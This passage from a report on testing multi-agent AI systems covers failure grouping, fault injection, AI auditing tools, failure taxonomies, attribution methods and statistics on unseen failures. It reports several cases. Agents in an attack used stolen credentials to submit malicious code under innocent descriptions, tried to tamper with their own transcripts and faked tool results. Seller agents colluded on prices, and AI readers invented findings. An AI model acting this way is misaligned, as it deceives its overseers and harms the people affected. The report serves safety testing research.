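The headline number needs some care because 361 of the 565 groups contain only one failure. The sibling tasks are a better guide to which failures are repeatable. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 94 had at least three sibling tasks to judge by. For 20 of these 94, the same error recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings, and for 26 it recurred in some but fewer than two-thirds. It did not recur in any sibling for the other 48, about half of the 94.

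The number of failure modes found by automatic grouping also depends partly on how finely the tester chooses to divide the failures. A stricter setting splits the same 1,244 failures into 659 groups. In a separate test on 961 failures, removing the check on each group's overall similarity left 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures.

Building the tests was a large part of the work. In 1,451 rounds of construction, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewing model then rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that would have earned full marks without doing the intended work. People inspected 20 of the finished environments and found that six still had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format, so a failure in one of those six could be due to the test rather than the system being tested.

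Adding agents would not be enough to adapt this to groups, because the system looks for an explanation only when a task's checker reports failure. Seller agents that colluded to fix prices but completed every sale would pass. *ProbeAgent* cites one system that does examine groups, EAIR by Ma and co-workers, which builds small simulated firms where each agent stays within its own permissions but the agents together may break one of the firm's rules.

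### Breaking parts of a running group

Fault injection means deliberately damaging part of a system while it runs. Software engineers also call it chaos engineering, a name associated with Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program switched off the company's own servers at random during working hours. This showed which failures the service survived, at times when engineers were available to repair the others.

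In the purchasing system, a tester could:

- delay or drop a message between the buyer and the checker
- deliver the same approval twice
- restore last week's version of the supplier list
- restart one agent with an empty memory
- replace one agent's answer with a plausible mistake.

The tester knows the fault in advance but not how the agents will respond. A duplicate approval might lead to a double payment, or it might lead the payer to suspect fraud and stop paying everyone, which few people would have listed as a hazard.

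In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), one of the main studies of this kind on language-model agents, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues compared how three team structures performed when some agents were faulty. They made an agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle errors or by inserting errors directly into its messages. Teams in which one agent directed two others, who could also talk to each other, lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two structures. The teams were small and the tasks short, so the ranking may not hold for dozens of agents over 12 hours. The study also measured only task performance, so it would miss harmful behaviour by a team that still got the right answer.

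Fault injection becomes exploratory when the program chooses new faults based on what earlier ones caused. The program can't try every combination, because ten kinds of fault, five agents and 20 possible moments give 1,000 single faults and 499,500 pairs. A grid could help, with features such as how long the group takes to recover and how many agents the fault eventually affects. The program would then alter the faults that led to unusual recoveries, instead of testing only crashes that every group survives.

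### AI auditors

A language model can invent a story that random changes to settings can't produce, such as a supplier claiming that the payer's owner has died. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a person writes a short instruction about what to investigate. An auditor model then makes up the scenario, plays the users and the tools, and adapts to what the tested model does. Another model scores the transcript afterwards.

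Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. A fairly unexpected finding was that some models tried to report their employer for supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless in the scenario, such as putting sugar in sweets. The models seemed to respond more to the scenario's resemblance to a whistleblowing story than to any harm in it.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how often auditing agents could find a flaw that researchers had planted in a model. A single agent identified the flaw in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the figure rose to 42%. The models involved are now old and current auditors may do better, but these results suggest that one clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no flaws. A planted flaw may also be easier or harder to find than one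 that arose naturally.

These tools mostly test one model at a time. An auditor can simulate a group by writing the messages of all the other agents, but the tested model is then responding to one model's imitation of a group. It would probably be better for the auditor to design the scenario, start several real agents in it and intervene only as an outsider. The auditor would lose some control over what happens, and each run would cost more.

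### What the chosen features hide

A search for variety can only detect differences in what it measures. Two runs of the purchasing agents may each complete 90% of their tasks with six messages per agent, but in one the payer sends money to a forged account. Both runs fall in the same cell, and the program may discard the one with the forgery. Keeping every trace prevents this loss, but someone still needs a reason to read the trace that contains the forgery.

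Adding features helps only up to a point, because each one multiplies the number of cells. With ten intervals per feature, three features make 1,000 cells and six make a million. The documentation for OpenMOLE, the software that includes Pattern Space Exploration, recommends using two or three features.

A program can also learn features from the results. Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer tested this in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. They compared features defined by people, random features, and features that a neural network learned from images of the patterns, either before or during the search. In their tests, learning during the search worked about as well as training beforehand on patterns chosen by experts. A later system built a branching set of feature spaces during the search. According to *Hierarchically-Organized Latent Modules*, it took fewer than 15,000 steps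 to find moving patterns that emit other patterns, which nobody had known to exist in two-dimensional Lenia. They appeared in a branch of "wavy" patterns, where the researchers would not have expected them.

This is good evidence that learned features can lead to real surprises, but it comes from pictures, and traces are much longer and messier. The nearest equivalent for agents is *ProbeAgent*, which groups failures by the meaning of their written explanations. When its developers compared these groups with eight fixed categories, they found that the 264 failures in the category for incomplete work were spread over 163 groups. However, a language model wrote the explanations, so a detail it left out can't affect the grouping. Learned features may also separate runs by things that don't matter, such as the agents' tone.

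### Paying for enough runs

Searches of this kind need many evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge for MAP-Elites in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. In the flock experiment, each search simulated 100,000 settings 100 times each, for a total of ten million simulations. The agents in *ProbeAgent* used about 390,000 input tokens per run, which would cost almost $2 at the hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens. Ten million runs would therefore cost about $20 million. A tester with $3,000 could afford about 1,500 runs of one agent, or 150 runs of a group of ten. If each group configuration were run ten times, those 150 runs would cover 15 configurations, barely enough for a grid of nine cells.

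Two methods can reduce the number of full runs the search needs. Vassiliades and Mouret observed that the best solutions in different cells tend to have a lot in common, and proposed concentrating the search on the part of the space they share. If most of the configurations that go wrong have many agents and a shared folder, for example, the search can breed new configurations from those. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) describes replacing some of the compute-heavy runs with a predictive model that needs little compute. Both methods rely on new findings resembling what the search has already found. They should be good at filling in the map around known failures, but may steer the search away from a failure that resembles none of them.

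Noise adds to the problem by making some configurations look worse than they are. Suppose a fairly ordinary configuration fails in 10% of its runs. If each configuration is run four times, as in MADRID, all four runs will fail about once in 10,000 tries. A search that tries 100,000 such configurations and keeps the worst result in each cell will find about ten that appear to fail every time. Rerunning configurations before accepting their results removes most of these misleading results.

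Averaging repeated runs can hide rare failures. Chérel and colleagues placed each setting on the grid by the median of its 100 simulations, which is sensible for flocking models. But if a configuration of AI agents works in 90 runs and ends in disaster in ten, the median won't show the disasters. A tester who cares about rare failures should put individual runs on the grid, or add the spread between runs as a feature.

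### Searchers that share a blind spot

GPT-5.6 Sol built the tests in *ProbeAgent*, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged whether they matched. It was also one of the models tested. The reviewer worked in a separate session, which prevents it from just repeating the builder's reasoning, but it is still the same model. If GPT-5.6 Sol misses an ambiguity in an instruction, it may write a test that depends on the ambiguity, approve that test at review and attribute the failure to the agent. It may also never build a test for a danger it overlooks in its own work.

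Two people examined 30 failures and accepted 90% of the descriptions that the system had assigned. They also rejected 83% of similar but wrong descriptions. These results support the descriptions reasonably well, but the check did not cover failures that the system never provoked.

The obvious response is to mix searchers from different developers. Different models share many mistakes but not all of them, which indirectly supports this approach. Repeated searching brought an improvement from 13% to 42% in Anthropic's audits, but those investigators all ran on the same model. Nobody seems to have measured how many more group failures a mixed set of searchers would find on the same budget. A simple experiment would compare the number of failure modes two searchers find together with the number either would find alone on twice the budget. If one finds 30 and the other finds 25, with 20 in common,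 the pair has found 35.

A good mixture of searchers should include some that aren't language models. A program that changes settings at random, or cuts a connection at a random moment, isn't limited to what seems plausible, so it will sometimes try things that no model would have suggested. Most of those runs will be a waste of money. The mixture should also include people, because they think of tricks like the new channel that fooled Ash.

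## Recognising and confirming a failure that nobody defined in advance

A search by people or programs produces traces, and someone must then decide which of them contain a failure. Software testers call whatever makes this decision a test oracle. For a program that adds numbers, the oracle can be a list of correct sums. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the oracle problem as the difficulty of testing a system when the correct output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. Unanticipated failures are especially hard to recognise because no one has written a check for them.

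*AgentAssay* (2026) points out that agents often have a range of acceptable behaviour rather than a single correct output. The purchasing agents might choose a different supplier in each of three runs, and all three choices could be acceptable. A group of agents may also fail without any visible sign. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finished without an error message.

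### Checks that need no list of failures

An invariant is a condition that should hold in every run, such as "no agent spends beyond its budget". The tester doesn't have to foresee how an agent might overspend, because a runaway loop, a misread quantity and a forged invoice can all break this rule. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents involving deployed agents, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. A hard limit on spending would probably have caught many of them.

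Groups of agents need their own invariants. If ten buyers each have a limit of $1,000 and each spends $900, none has exceeded its limit, but together they have spent $9,000, which is $4,000 more than their department's $5,000 budget. Some failures break no rule that anyone thought to write. For example, the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game could have matched prices to the penny without exceeding any budget.

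Comparing the group with a single agent, as scaling studies do, can be another check, because it shows where the group does worse. Suppose one agent handles 95 of 100 orders correctly and the three purchasing agents handle 80. The tester can start with the orders that only the single agent got right. Both set-ups need access to the same information, because if they differ in what the agents know as well as in how they are organised, nobody can tell which difference affected the result. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) cite work by Ao and co-workers on this point in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The comparison is little help with tasks that need a group, such as competing on price.

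A tester can also make a change that shouldn't matter and see whether it does. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed this approach, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of a number can still check that a program gives the same square for its negative. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) stresses that the method is efficient because one such relation can check any number of automatically generated tests.

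The tester might rename the agents or change the order in which they speak. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the environment and ignores the wording of the answers, so two descriptions of the same meeting should lead to the same calendar entry. Suppose two suppliers offer identical goods at the same price. The buyer picks supplier A in 18 of 20 runs when A is listed first, and in 5 of 20 when A is listed second. The tester has found a bias without defining a good choice of supplier.

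Some of these alarms will be false. Renaming the checker "assistant", for example, may reasonably change the role the other agents infer for it. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a manual check of 937 apparent violations, many of which were not faults.

Anomaly detection compares each run with earlier ones and flags whatever is unusual. If an order normally takes six messages and one takes 60, someone should read that trace. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) applies the idea to individual steps. The researchers trained a model on only 103 successful runs, then used it to look for the faulty steps in 88 failed ones. The method needs no examples of failure, but the normal runs must be good, because if sellers fix prices in every run, an honest run will be flagged as the anomaly.

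### Reading traces without categories

In open reading, people read traces without a list of failures to look for, write down whatever seems wrong and group their notes afterwards. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes reading 900 single-agent traces this way and finding four patterns. In one, the agent couldn't find what it had to look up and substituted something similar. An automatic check would have marked those answers wrong without showing what they had in common.

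The best-known example for groups of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which lists 14 failure modes. It comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Mert Cemri, Ion Stoica and colleagues. They built the categories from 150 traces and sorted them into three classes: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. Withholding information belongs to the second class, and stopping before the task is complete belongs to the third.

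To check that the definitions were clear, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was κ = 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates. Suppose two people look through 100 traces for agents that stop too early. Each finds ten, and six traces are on both lists. They also agree that 86 traces are free of the problem, so pₒ = 0.92. That sounds excellent, but chance alone would give

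pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82,

so κ = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. To reach 0.88 they would have to agree on about 98 of the 100 traces.

A κ of 0.88 is therefore high, although 15 traces is a small sample. This agreement shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but the list may still be incomplete, because a failure that every annotator overlooks doesn't lower κ.

The number of categories is also partly a matter of choice. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an earlier version of the study, had 18 failure modes in four classes. Cemri and colleagues then extended the labelling with a language model as judge, and the collection now has over 1,600 annotated traces. Using a model as judge makes the labels less certain. When several models judged the same runs in *MAESTRO*, their judgments differed on the detailed causes of failure.

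### What MAST leaves out

The systems behind MAST were small teams doing set tasks, mostly in programming and mathematics, and a run counted as a failure if the team didn't achieve its objective. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that the list covers every failure. Several of the failures that matter most in larger or more open systems don't fit it well:

- **Harmful success.** Sellers that fix prices and complete every sale have achieved their objective.
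- **Waste.** *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* notes that MAST has no category for inefficiency, and mentions a system that made ten separate calls to fetch ten songs when one would have done.
- **Agents with different owners.** *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failure modes with no MAST equivalent, such as an agent not discovering that another has the ability it needs. Some MAST modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent has its own private context.
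- **Crowds.** Someone reading the job-queue traces with MAST in hand might label each agent's polling "step repetition", which is one of the 14 modes, and miss that the damage came from the total.

An exploratory tester can still start from the 14 labels, as long as there is also a "something else" label and a person reads the traces given that label.

### 1,300 transcripts in six days

Open reading becomes much harder when the traces are long. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes trying to read the records of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files.

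Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million (an invented figure) and a person can read 20,000 tokens an hour, reading them all once would take 325,000 hours, or about 160 years of full-time work. Roig's traces were typically tens of thousands of tokens long, so all 900 together might be no longer than a few of these transcripts.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed other agents. This used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided the credits for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly.

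METR calls these agents "often-unreliable" and gives examples. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

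Even counting the cases was difficult. A classifier found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but it seems to have applied the criterion narrowly. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Another automated search found 96 transcripts with faked tool calls, where the agent had replaced the real result of a command with one of its own, but it missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about. Those fakes were small tests and easy to spot, but they mean that a transcript is not always an accurate record of what an agent did.

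To check how complete their data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check was useful because an earlier batch of about 285 transcripts had come from a search for signs of intrusion, so it could show how agents attacked but not how many did not take part.

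METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents. Other testers will probably face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. They can reduce the risk of error by reading a random sample of traces themselves, in addition to the ones the AI readers pick out. If 5% of traces contain a particular failure, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

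### Finding the cause by taking things away

Once someone has recognised a failure, the next step is to find what caused it. If the tester can replay the run, she can remove messages until the failure disappears. Programmers call the systematic version delta debugging. Suppose the payer sends money to the wrong account after 16 messages:

1. Replay the run without the first eight messages, then without the last eight.
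2. If the failure still occurs in one of the replays, keep the messages from that replay and halve them again.
3. If it disappears in both, it needs something from each half, so remove smaller pieces instead.
4. Stop when removing any of the remaining messages prevents the failure.

If a single message caused the failure, a tester can isolate it among 16 messages in four rounds of removing half the remaining candidates and replaying the conversation. Agents behave differently from run to run, so each replay has to be repeated. A failure that occurs in 20% of replays will not appear in ten consecutive replays about 11% of the time, even if the tester removed nothing relevant. Deleting a message can also leave a conversation that makes no sense, so it may be better to replace the message with a harmless one.

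The same method works for agents, but it can mislead when a failure depends on how many there are. If 11 agents use the server that can handle 10, removing any one of them ends the overload, so each agent appears to be the cause. If 16 use it, the server stays overloaded whichever one is removed, so none appears to be the cause. The tester has to remove agents in groups to see that the cause is the total load.

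### Automated failure attribution

Replaying long runs is expensive, so researchers have tried to find the causes of failures from the trace alone, which is called failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, which *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses a different definition, in which the blame moves to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Suppose the buyer writes the wrong quantity at step 3 and the checker approves it at step 7. The buyer is at fault under the first definition, and the checker under the second. A firm could reasonably fix either agent, but an accuracy score counts only one answer as correct.

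Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the first benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and step. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores on it among the eight methods they compared. Their method uses a language model to map which earlier steps each step takes information from, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards. In one example, an agent fetched a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

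| Study | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The original benchmark | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 220 failures with full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | The same, with replays | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | The original benchmark | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 failures with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

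Progress has been quick, but the best method still picks the wrong step in almost half of the original cases. The much higher scores in the last row come from a benchmark that researchers built by inserting one error into a successful run. *ReCast* (2026) reports that they kept only the runs that failed because of the inserted error. The correct step is therefore known for certain, but a single planted error is probably easier to find than a failure that developed over several exchanges.

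Better models alone haven't solved the problem. When Deng and colleagues showed three 2026 models the whole trace and asked for the decisive step, the models were right 15% to 18% of the time. They came within three steps in 61% to 73% of cases, about as often as the new method did. Getting that close can save a lot of reading in a trace of 100 steps, but in a trace of ten, always guessing the fifth step would do about as well.

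Exploratory testers can also expect lower accuracy than the table shows, because they may have no correct answer to give the method when a failure is unanticipated. The scores above from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* are for cases where the method was given the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy at finding the step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

People disagree about causes too, especially in long traces. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in each failed run. Their agreement, measured with a multi-annotator kappa, was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for runs averaging 120. Some of the answers counted as machine mistakes may therefore be debatable.

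### Why a striking trace is not yet a finding

A tester who reads a failed run and sees the checker approve an obvious error will naturally conclude that bad checking caused the failure. But she also needs to know how often the same thing happens in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared the two for the MAST mode "incorrect verification":

| Model | Failed runs with the mode | Successful runs with the mode |
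|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The mode is more common in failed runs, so it may well contribute to failure. But half of the last model's successful runs also contained it, so a tester who read only failed runs would have overestimated its importance.

Apparent failures can also arise by chance. Suppose a tester compares two configurations on 100 independent measures, such as message length, number of retries and time to finish. She uses the 5% level, meaning that a measure with no real difference has a 5% chance of appearing to show one. If the configurations don't differ at all, she should still expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms, each with traces that seem to illustrate it. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%.

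The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks, which here gives 0.05%. This can be a strict test. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 forecasting questions. Their exploratory analysis suggested that one differed from the others, but no difference between pairs was statistically significant after the correction. They had also written down five predictions beforehand and, to their credit, reported the two that failed as well as the three that came true. If each prediction had an even chance, three or more would come true half the time, so this is weak support.

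In open reading, a person who reads 50 traces looking for anything odd has implicitly considered thousands of possible oddities. The number of checks is unknown, so the reader cannot correct for multiple comparisons.

### A fresh test with the failure defined beforehand

The remedy is to treat whatever the exploration found as a hypothesis and test it on new runs. Before starting them, the tester should:

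1. define the failure precisely enough for someone else to recognise it, for example "the payer sends money to an account that no person approved"
2. choose the configuration, and a second one that differs only in the suspected cause
3. fix the number of runs and the result that would count as confirmation
4. arrange for whoever labels the runs not to know which configuration they came from
5. commit to reporting the result either way.

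The runs that suggested the hypothesis can't count towards confirming it, because the tester chose the hypothesis to fit them.

Suppose that in one exploratory run the buyer copied a bank account number from an email into the shared folder, and the payer used it. The tester suspects that the buyer's permission to edit the folder is the cause. She does 50 new runs with that permission and 50 without it, sending the same kind of email each time. The failure occurs in nine of the runs with the permission and one of the runs without it. If the permission made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The permission therefore probably matters, but the one failure without it suggests that the failure can also happen another way.

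A second test removes most false alarms. Suppose there are 100 suspected failures, of which ten are real, and a test detects 80% of real ones. At the 5% significance level, the first round flags on average eight real failures and 4.5 false ones, so over a third of the flagged cases are false. Testing the flagged cases again on fresh runs leaves about 6.4 real failures and 0.2 false ones. The second round also drops one or two real failures, so a serious suspected failure that it doesn't confirm may deserve a larger test. Follow-up tests can shorten a list considerably, as they did in *ProbeAgent*.

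Claims about what caused a failure, how often it occurs or whether a change prevents it require a fresh test, but a single accurate trace is enough to show that the failure can happen.

Confirming a rare failure may be too expensive. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the earlier hypothetical price of $11,520 for a 12-hour run with 80 frontier agents, this would cost over $3.4 million. She could instead save the state of the original run just before the failure and replay it from there many times. That would show how often agents fail once they are in that situation, but not how often they get into it.

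## Estimating how many failure modes remain unseen

A tester who has confirmed a list of failure modes still doesn't know how many are missing from it. Statisticians can estimate that number from how often she has seen each known failure mode. Most of the methods they use were developed for counting animal species.

Suppose the purchasing firm has run its three agents 400 times, each time with a random selection of orders, and has found 14 distinct failure modes. Five appeared in exactly one run, three in exactly two runs, and six in three or more.

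### The chance of something new

Irving John Good published the basic method, now called Good-Turing estimation, in his 1953 paper *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. He credited the idea to Alan Turing.

If any one of the 400 runs had been the last, its only new failure modes would have been those that appeared in none of the other 399. Five modes appeared in only one run each, so the average over all 400 runs is 5/400 = 0.0125 new modes per run. The next run should be much like the others, so the discovery probability is about 1.25%, and the firm should expect to wait about 80 runs for its next new failure mode.

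The time since testers last found a new failure mode is a poor guide to how many remain unseen. With a discovery probability of 1.25% per run, the chance of finding nothing new in 50 runs is 0.9875⁵⁰, or about 53%.

### How many are left

In 1987, the statistician Anne Chao published an estimate of the total number of species, now known as Chao2. If n runs have revealed S failure modes, with Q₁ of them seen in one run and Q₂ in two, the estimate is

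S + ((n − 1)/n) × Q₁²/(2Q₂) = 14 + (399/400) × 5²/(2 × 3) ≈ 18.

About four failure modes would then be missing from the list. The formula is easiest to understand if all the rare modes are equally common, so that each turns up λ times on average in 400 runs:

1. The chance that such a mode appears in no run is e^−λ. The chance that it appears in one run is λe^−λ, and in two runs ½λ²e^−λ.
2. The number of modes seen twice should therefore be λ/2 times the number seen once. Since 3 = 5 × λ/2, λ is 1.2.
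3. The number seen once should be λ times the number never seen. Since 5 = 1.2 × 4.2, about 4.2 modes remain unseen.

The factor 399/400 is a small correction for the limited number of runs.

In practice, some failure modes are much rarer than others, and the ones the firm has missed will tend to be the rarest. More unseen modes must then exist to produce the same counts, which is why Chao2 is a lower-bound estimate. The estimate is also imprecise, since the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives about 15 to 40. If one of the three modes seen twice had turned up only once, the estimate would have been 23.

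Both methods depend on what counts as one failure mode. In *ProbeAgent*, 361 of the 1,244 failures were the only ones in their group, which gives a Good-Turing estimate of 29% for the chance that the next failure would be of a new kind. This estimate is rough because the system chose many of its tests in response to earlier failures. A stricter grouping would probably raise it, even with the same agents. A failure that nobody recognises in the traces isn't counted, even if it happens in every run.

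### A week of testing on one program

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these tools to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. In one example, a fuzzer, which feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to other software, tested an image-processing program for a week. Each path through the program's code counted as a species. The estimated totals in the first two rows below follow from the counts of paths seen once and twice.

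| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | | | 5,408 |

After 12 hours, the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours, it was almost ten times lower. But the last new path had appeared 18 minutes before the first check and only 31 seconds before the second, so anyone judging by that gap would have thought discoveries were speeding up.

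The estimated total was less steady. It fell by over 1,000 between the first two checks, and by the end of the week the fuzzer had found more paths than the total estimated at 24 hours. One reason may be that the fuzzer builds new inputs from those that have already reached new code, rather than sampling at random. Even so, in tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as testing went on.

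The total covers only the paths that this fuzzer could find given unlimited time. Likewise, the purchasing firm's 18 failure modes are those that more runs of the same kind would eventually reveal. They don't include a failure that requires a hostile supplier if no run has one.

If a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, a Good-Turing estimate that counts only crashes is zero, which is no help. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a better use of the method, which is to estimate the chance of seeing any new kind of behaviour. When no error has appeared, this chance is an upper bound on the chance of seeing an error, since an error would itself be new. A tester of multi-agent systems could group runs by, for example, which agents acted and what they changed. The bound fails if a harmful run falls into the same group as a harmless one.

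Böhme also uses a formula from ecology to predict what more testing would find. If Q₀ is the estimated number of unseen modes, m further runs should reveal about

Q₀ × [1 − (1 − Q₁/(nQ₀ + Q₁))^m]

new ones. For the purchasing firm, another 400 runs should reveal about three of the missing four. Multiplying 400 by 1.25% would give five, but the discovery probability falls as the firm finds more. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample, so 800 runs is about as far as the firm should go.

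### A failure that has never appeared

The firm may be more worried about one particular failure that has not happened in any of the 400 runs, such as a payment to a forged account. If this failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure occurs in at most about 0.75% of runs.

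Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is close to 3/n for n runs. A rate of 0.75% would mean 7,500 forged payments in a million runs. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the firm would need three million runs without a forged payment. At the earlier hypothetical price of $12 per agent-hour, a one-hour run with three agents costs $36, so the 400 runs would cost $14,400 and three million would cost $108 million.

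The bound applies to one failure at a time. Several unseen failures could each occur in less than 0.75% of runs and still add up to more than that. Good-Turing estimates their combined rate, but neither method measures how much harm they would do.

### Failure rates too low to test

Very low failure rates take too long to measure by testing, as aircraft engineers found decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure.

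Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run without failure for t₀ hours. The chance that it lasts another t hours is

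t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

A tester who already has strong reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but very little of that confidence comes from the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that if she needs to establish an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, and can test it for only 1,000, she essentially has to believe in the million hours before she starts. Arup could justify such a belief about its bridge because it had measured the force that caused the sway and had a formula for the limit. Firms that run agents rarely have comparable evidence.

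A developer's good record doesn't help much either. On similar assumptions, if a firm has built ten systems and all ten have been reliable enough, the next one has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of being reliable enough too. That is reassuring for a product whose failure would do little harm, but far too low for a system that could cause a disaster.

How much this matters in practice depends on how much harm a failure would do. A firm that can tolerate one wrong payment in 1,000 runs needs about 3,000 clean runs to show that its system meets that standard, which is expensive but possible. Testing alone can't show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion runs.

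### Why new discoveries become more expensive

Frequent failures tend to show up first, so the ones that remain are harder to find. Suppose a system has one failure mode that occurs in a tenth of runs, another in a hundredth, another in a thousandth, and so on. Each new failure mode will take about ten times as many runs to find as the one before.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a military control system whose average time between failures rose to 3.6 times its earlier value as programmers debugged it, but this required almost 12 times as much total testing. They also report that in some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

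Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured the cost of discovery on almost 300 programs, using over four years of computing time. They distinguish between finding the same bugs faster and finding more bugs:

- With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time.
- To find one more bug in the same time, it might need twice as many machines, then twice as many again for the next.

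In Böhme and Falk's data, the bugs that one machine found in almost six hours would have taken 512 machines less than a minute. But in one program, 64 machines would have covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight. Böhme and Falk calculated these figures instead of running that many machines. They took records from ordinary runs and divided the times by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share their findings instantly. Finding new bugs would therefore take more machines than the figures suggest.

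A slowdown doesn't always last, however. In one program, code coverage rose suddenly after a slower period, and the researchers had to extend the test to three months to follow the change.

Fuzzers can try over 1,000 inputs per second, while a tester of agents may have only a few hundred runs and so will miss many failures that would count as common in fuzzing. However, the rule that new failures take more and more runs to find applies to repeating the same kind of search. A tester may find more by changing the tasks, the searcher or the number of agents than by doing another 400 similar runs.

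### Two searches of the same code

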